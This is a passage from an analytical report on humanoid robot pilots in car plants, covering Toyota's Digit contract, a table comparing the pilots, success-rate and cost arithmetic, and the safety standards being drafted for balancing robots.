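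Digit's job avoids most of the problems of other pilots. Totes are rigid, come in standard sizes and have handles or rims that a simple gripper can hold. The robot does not have to recognise loose parts, as Apollo 2 does, or hold a powered tool, as XPeng's Iron did. A delay of a few seconds in moving a tote also does not usually stop the line. The task is probably the easiest of the four for a robot, which helps explain why it was the first to lead to a contract.

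The announcement gave no success rate, cycle time or number of totes from the trial. Readers therefore cannot tell how well Digit performed during that year, only that Toyota was satisfied enough to continue.

### What a paid contract proves

The customer mainly risks some floor space and staff time in a trial, and can learn something useful even if the robot does badly. A contract after a trial means that the customer has seen the robot work, compared it with the alternatives and decided to pay for it. Toyota had about a year of observations that nobody outside the project has seen, and its decision is indirect evidence of what they showed.

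Figure and BMW signed their agreement before the robot had worked at Spartanburg, so the agreement could not reflect any experience there, whereas Toyota signed after its own trial.

A service contract is also stronger evidence than a purchase. The parts supplier Fulin owns the AgiBot robots it bought whether or not they are useful. A customer that pays for a service has a reason to cancel or not renew if the robots stand idle. The robot supplier usually has to maintain the robots too, so frequent breakdowns cost it money.

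In November 2026, the logistics company GXO agreed with Apptronik to put up to 1,000 Apollo robots into warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics and Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Those trials have not taken place, so the agreement is better evidence of what GXO hopes for than of what Apollo can do.

Even a contract without such conditions doesn't show that a robot is as fast as a person or cheaper. GXO has paid for Digit at a warehouse in Georgia since 2024, and Agility reported in November 2025 that the robots had moved more than 100,000 totes there. That averages roughly 270 totes per weekday over about 17 months. A worker who took 20 seconds per tote could move as many in an hour and a half. The robots may have spent much of their time waiting for totes, or GXO may have started slowly, but nobody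 could have learned of the low volume from the contract alone.

Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* judges robots by their reliability, their speed compared with a person, their cost and operating constraints, and whether their skills transfer to other tasks. Toyota's contract provides evidence mainly about cost, and that evidence is weak because the price is secret. Agility could be charging less than the service costs to provide, to win a well-known carmaker as a customer. Toyota could also be paying partly to learn about humanoids before its competitors do.

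Digit at Toyota Canada nevertheless belongs in stage 5, routine work under a commercial contract. Like the Galbot S1 at CATL, it is placed there because of a customer's decision rather than published results. The evidence dates from the February 2026 agreement, so it shows that Toyota was willing to pay for the work but not how reliably the seven robots have done it since.

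## The pilots compared by task, metric, number and stage

Most humanoid robots in car plants pick up a part or a bin and put it down somewhere else. They are hard to rank at this because no company has published a success rate, a cycle time and an intervention count for the same run.

Audi announced its own test in October 2026. It is trying out Agile One, a mobile humanoid from the Munich company Agile Robots, in its production laboratory in Ingolstadt, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026). The robot takes components out of bins and arranges them in the order the assembly stations need. This proof of concept is at stage 2. Volvo's work at Ghent is also at stage 2. The AEON robots' first task there is to place components in two fixtures, according to Potter's *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers*.

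Grouped by task, from loading machines to assembly and then the unclear cases, the pilots compare as follows:

| Pilot | Task | Robots at once | Longest documented work | Success rate | Cycle time | Interventions | Reported by | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, nut station | Placing nuts on a fixture | 2 | 3 hours | 90.2% (March), 98% (July) | 76 s (March) | Not disclosed | Xiaomi | 3 |
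| BMW Spartanburg, Figure 02 | Loading sheet metal for welding | 1 | 1,250 hours of runtime | Not disclosed | 84 s required, result not disclosed | Not disclosed | Figure, BMW | 4 |
| Volvo Ghent, AEON | Placing parts in fixtures | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Volvo | 2 |
| Xiaomi, side covers | Sorting covers into a rack | 2 | 8 hours | 90% (July) | Not disclosed | None claimed, no log | Xiaomi | 3 |
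| Xiaomi, parts bins | Folding empty bins | 2 | Not disclosed | 90% (July) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Xiaomi | 3, tentatively |
| BMW Spartanburg, Figure 03 | Sequencing parts | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Figure, BMW | 1 |
| Mercedes-Benz, Apollo 2 | Sequencing brackets | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 96% | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Google DeepMind | 3, tentatively |
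| Hyundai Georgia, Atlas | Sorting roof racks | 1 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Hyundai, *60 Minutes* | 2 |
| Audi Ingolstadt, Agile One | Sequencing parts | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Audi | 2 |
| Toyota Canada, Digit | Unloading totes | 7 in use | Trial of about a year, hours not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Toyota, Agility, press | 5 |
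| CATL, Galbot S1 | Handling and picking materials | Not disclosed | March to June 2026, hours not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Galaxy General | 5, tentatively |
| Zeekr, Walker S Lite | Packing and securing cargo | 1, apparently | 21 days, hours not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | UBTech | 3 |
| Zeekr, Walker S1 | Mainly carrying and sorting | Several dozen | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | UBTech | 2, possibly 3 |
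| Tesla, Optimus | Battery cells, other tasks unnamed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Tesla, press | 2 |
| NIO, BYD and Audi FAW, Walker S series | Inspection or labelling | Apparently 1 at NIO, otherwise not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | UBTech, press | 2, tentatively |
| BMW Leipzig, AEON | Unnamed, probably inspection | 2 planned | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | BMW, Hexagon | 3, tentatively |
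| XPeng, Iron | Tightening screws | Not disclosed | About a year, hours not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | XPeng | 2 or 3 |
| Xiaomi, emblem station | Mounting the front emblem | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Xiaomi | Unclear |
| SAIC-GM, "Nengzai No. 1" | Processing battery cells | Not disclosed | March to summer 2026, hours not disclosed | Not disclosed | About 2 s | Not disclosed | AgiBot | 3, possibly 4 |
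| Fulin, AgiBot A2-W | Not disclosed | Not disclosed (nearly 100 bought) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | AgiBot | Unclear |
| FAW-Volkswagen and Dongfeng Liuzhou, Walker series | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | UBTech | 2, if training took place |

Only four of these jobs have a published success rate, and all four are at stage 3; none of the three pilots at stage 4 or 5 has one. A company with a short trial has little to report except its success rate, while a supplier with a paying customer can cite the contract. The stages are therefore a poor guide to reliability. Digit may be better at its job than Xiaomi's robots are at theirs, or it may have a job in which failures matter less.

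### Why most of the robots move or sort parts

Eleven of the 21 entries mainly involve moving or sorting parts. Three involve loading a fixture, two probably involve inspection and two are assembly jobs. Few assembly results are available. XPeng gave up on having humanoids work with screws, and Xiaomi has reported nothing about its emblem station since March. Nobody appears to have published a success rate for a humanoid fastening a part to a car.

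Tolerance for error explains much of this. Suppose a robot's placement error in one direction follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. The robot will land within 5 millimetres of its target, which was Figure's limit at Spartanburg, 98.8% of the time. If the job allows only 2 millimetres, the same robot succeeds 68% of the time, and if it allows only 1 millimetre, 38%. A bin or a trolley slot often allows more than 5 millimetres, while a screw hole often allows much less than 1. Sorting also leaves time for a second try.

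In the loading jobs, a conventional machine completes the critical step. Xiaomi's station tightens the nut and BMW's welding robots join the sheet metal, so the strength of the joint doesn't depend on how well the humanoid controls force. XPeng's Iron had to do the tightening itself, which put the load on its hand.

People were still doing these jobs because the parts vary in position. A conventional arm on a fixed path needs each part in the same place every time, which is hard to arrange for loose brackets in a bin. A robot with cameras and a trained model can cope with some variation. In sequencing, it has to do so when picking up a part, but it has a wide tolerance when putting the part down. Assembly also requires placing the part on a small target, where accuracy matters most, and the part can shift in the robot's hand, so errors in the grasp carry over to the placement.

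Inspection is probably rare among the pilots because a fixed camera or an ordinary arm with a scanner can do most of it.

### What Xiaomi's success rate and BMW's totals can answer

Xiaomi's 90.2% measures how often the robots got a pair of nuts right in March, but it gives almost no information about wear. If a part of the robot fails once every 300 hours on average, there is only about a 1% chance of seeing that failure in a three-hour trial, while in 1,250 hours it would happen about four times. The forearm failures at Spartanburg were probably of this kind.

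BMW's totals have the opposite weakness. BMW Group reports that Figure 02 moved more than 90,000 components in around 1,250 operating hours, which makes about 30,000 cycles of three parts. If all of those cycles were successes, the number of failures that came with them depends on a success rate that neither company has published:

| Success rate | Failed cycles alongside 30,000 successes |
|---|---|
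| 90.2% (Xiaomi in March) | About 3,260 |
| 98% (Xiaomi in July) | About 610 |
| 99% (the lower limit of Figure's target) | About 300 |
| 99.9% | About 30 |

The runtime is consistent with any of these. At the required 84 seconds, 30,000 cycles take 700 hours, which leaves 550 hours unexplained. Even 3,260 failed cycles would account for only 76 of those hours.

Xiaomi's metric is more useful for deciding how many people to keep near the station, while BMW's is more useful for deciding how many spare forearms to order. Xiaomi ran about 142 cycles in three hours, which is too few to estimate the need for spares yet. BMW's Spartanburg pilot ran about 211 times as many, and its data could probably guide staffing too if Figure released its logs.

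### Six figures that would make the pilots comparable

The smallest useful set is attempts, successes, interventions, cycle time, hours and downtime. Take an invented eight-hour shift at a station with Xiaomi's 76-second pace:

| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Scheduled hours | 8 |
| Downtime | 40 minutes |
| Average cycle time | 72 seconds |
| Attempts | 340 |
| Successes | 330 |
| Interventions | 6 |

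The robot's success rate is 97.1% (330 ÷ 340), and a person has to step in every 73 minutes of working time (440 ÷ 6). But the line needs about 379 cycles in eight hours, so the robot covers only 87% of the work, and a worker or another machine has to do the other 49 cycles. A company could truthfully describe this shift as eight hours at 97% success, faster than the line, without mentioning the shortfall.

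Leaving out any of the six figures hides something. Readers need downtime to tell whether a robot was waiting for parts or broken, and the number of attempts to tell whether a high success rate comes from 50 tries or 5,000. Average cycle time can also mislead because the line has to wait for slow cycles, so a company should ideally publish the times for the slowest 5% of cycles too.

The definitions also need to be strict. An attempt should count even if the robot abandons it. Taking over a robot from a control room is an intervention, just like freeing its wrist by hand. Downtime should include charging if no other robot covers the station, and safety stops if they last long enough to make the robot miss a cycle.

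For the March trial, Xiaomi published the hours, the cycle time and the success rate. It did not publish the number of attempts, though doing so would have revealed no trade secret.

Standards could make such reporting normal. In August 2026 China's industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including methods for testing and grading their capabilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). A shared grading test would help buyers compare robots, though it wouldn't show how a robot performs after months at a plant. In June the ministry and the state assets regulator also launched an initiative to reach regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026 and the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of 10,000. Suppliers can help meet that goal by placing more robots, even if the robots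 don't become more reliable.

### Would simpler machines do these jobs more cheaply?

Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, calls humanoids "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". According to MIT News, he thinks the chance that they will change the car industry is "quite small". *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that he thinks simpler automation can do many repetitive jobs for less money, and car plants are already so automated that there may be little productivity left to gain.

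His argument fits some of the pilots much better than others. At Xiaomi's nut station, the parts are identical and a feeder already delivers them, so a fixed arm with a camera and a small gripper seems the obvious alternative. The feeder might even place the nuts directly if engineers redesigned the fixture. Figure 02 loaded the same three sheet-metal parts for months, which an arm on a rail could also do if the racks held the parts accurately enough. A conveyor could carry Digit's totes where the floor plan allows one.

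Sequencing is harder to automate with a fixed arm because the parts vary and the robot may have to take the trolley away. A fixed arm can't move the trolley, but a pair of arms on wheels can. Sterling Anderson, General Motors' product chief, has said that hands are useful in a factory but "it's not clear that legs are". GM is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but don't walk. For most of the pilots' sorting jobs, a robot like GM's is probably a more serious competitor to the humanoid than a fixed arm is.

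#### The case for changing tasks

Carmakers that favour humanoids argue that they can use the robots without rebuilding workstations. Michael Nikolaides of BMW says in Auto Express' *Your next BMW could be built by a humanoid robot* that a humanoid's size and abilities suit it to almost any position a person fills now. Magnus Nilsson, Volvo's chief manufacturing officer, says AEON can fit into the company's existing production.

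The analyst Bill Ray makes this argument on economic grounds in *Humanoid robots 'the future' of car making, says BMW*. When a robot cost 17 million, it made sense to reorganise the factory around it. Robots are now much cheaper, but redesigning an assembly line is still expensive, so a carmaker saves more by choosing a robot that suits its existing line.

Whether this works out depends on how often the task changes:

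changes needed to break even = extra cost of the humanoid ÷ (cost of rebuilding a fixed station − cost of retraining the humanoid)

Suppose the humanoid costs $100,000 more than a fixed arm. If each change of task costs $60,000 at the fixed station and $10,000 with the humanoid, the humanoid breaks even after two changes. These numbers are illustrative, but the payback depends on how often the task changes. A nut station may stay the same for the life of a car model, so the humanoid might never earn back its extra cost. A sequencing area may get new parts several times a year.

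The saving also shrinks if the humanoid needs changes to the station, as at Spartanburg, or many new demonstrations, as for bin picking at Leipzig. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* learned new tasks from a few hours of demonstrations, but not reliably enough for a production line. The robot may also need different hands for a screw job and a sorting job.

Researchers disagree about how quickly this will improve. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says today's best systems can do complex tasks they have seen before but are highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics considers it fundamentally flawed to expect more data to solve this. But the start-up Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task absent from its training. This is an interesting research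 result, though in a factory the attempt would count as a failed cycle.

None of the companies appears to have published results for one robot that switched between two jobs on a live line. Carmakers would be paying extra mainly for that ability, so the case for humanoids over simpler machines still depends on what they are expected to do.

#### What the robots cost

A humanoid in a Western factory pilot costs roughly $90,000 to $100,000, according to the Miami Herald, which also cites a Bank of America projection of under $17,000 by 2030. At $95,000, a robot that works one eight-hour shift a day for three years, or about 6,000 hours, costs $16 an hour to buy. If the station needs a second robot to cover charging, that doubles to $32. At $17,000 each, two robots would cost less than $6 an hour. Repairs, supervision and engineers' time would then matter far more than the price of the robot.

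Figure says its newer robots at BMW cost about $25 an hour. Whether that is competitive with an American worker's wage depends on how much work a robot does in an hour. Ulrich Wieland, BMW's vice-president for logistics, said in August that the robots at Spartanburg were still slower than people, though improving quickly. At 80% of a worker's pace, a robot would cost about $31 to do what a worker does in an hour, and at 50% it would cost $50. Wieland didn't say how much slower the robots were, and it is unclear which expenses Figure's number includes.

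The suppliers' current prices may not last either. Agility, which supplies Toyota Canada, had revenue of about $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Most of the loss presumably came from development, so Agility isn't necessarily losing money on each robot it deploys. But investors are covering a large share of the technology's cost, and a carmaker planning ten years ahead can't assume they will keep doing so.

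### Safety standards for robots that balance

A conventional industrial robot is usually safest with the power off, but a two-legged robot falls over when its power is cut. If a 1.70-metre robot tipped like a rigid rod, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second (√(3 × 9.81 × 1.70)), or 25 kilometres an hour. People therefore need to stay at least the robot's height away from it, even when it is standing still, unless it can reliably stop without falling.

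Agility's Digit uses a "category 1" emergency stop. When someone presses the button, the motors keep their power until the robot has come to a safe halt, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This requires working motors and balance software, so a robot that has lost a leg motor may still fall.

Existing international standards don't fully cover balancing robots that move around factories, according to a proposal for a new standard by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots. The standards for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in factories.

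ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. It would cover robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. AEON, which has wheels at the ends of its legs, would be included if it has to balance. The standard would apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access.

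Work on the standard began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a supplier that is helping to write the standard. That would put publication around mid-2028. By summer 2026 the text was a committee draft, with a wider vote still to come, and it doesn't seem to have moved since. Part 1 covers only the robot. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating robots into a particular use, which carmakers will need just as much, because the same robot is more dangerous in a busy aisle than in a closed cell.

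The pilots show that carmakers can use humanoids before 2028, but without an agreed standard, the simplest way to protect workers is to keep them away from the robots. Toyota Canada's agreement predates the latest Digit model. Earlier models had to operate behind physical barriers, so Toyota Canada's robots presumably started out behind them. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he meant feet, the enclosures alone would take up about 2,800 square metres.

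Barriers also weaken the argument for a human shape, because they make a humanoid much more like a conventional robot cell than a worker on the line. A person can't easily step in for a few cycles when the robot fails, or share a rack of parts with it.

In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which is designed to work without the barriers. It detects people nearby and can stop or sit down to avoid hitting them, and it uses lights and sounds to warn them before it moves. The industry calls this "cooperative safety". McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* explains that the robot has to recognise that it is facing a person and not a pillar, then power off enough of itself to be harmless. Agility hasn't yet published results from a car plant where Digit 5 works without barriers.

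Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their enclosures within about 18 months, which would be before the ISO standard is due. He warns that a polished demonstration shows only what a robot does in ideal conditions, while its safety depends on how it handles rare and confusing situations. Simple arithmetic supports his warning. If a robot misjudged a person's position once in 10,000 encounters and met 200 people a shift, a one-day demonstration would have a 2% chance of revealing the problem. In a plant running ten such robots on two shifts, the error would occur about every two and a half days.

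China may get binding rules sooner. Xinhua reported that on 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety. The ministry is still asking for comments on whether to draft them, so the requirements don't exist yet. They could matter a great deal for the pilots, because more than half of those in the table are in China, where factories would have to comply.

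A robot on a broad wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids much of this uncertainty. In the United States, for example, the R15.08 standard for industrial mobile robots already has three parts, and ANSI, the American standards institute, lists a new 2026 part on what users must do to operate them safely. Wheels already have a cost advantage on a factory's flat floor, and the simpler safety case adds to it.

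All of the robots will lose some working time if the barriers are removed. Lu Peng of the carmaker FAW points out in Gasgoo that even today's collaborative robots either work in enclosed areas or slow down and become less efficient. For example, a humanoid that needed 70 seconds of Xiaomi's 76-second cycle would miss the cycle if it stopped for ten seconds when someone walked past. With one such stop in every 20 cycles, it would finish only 95% of its cycles on time, even if it placed every nut correctly.
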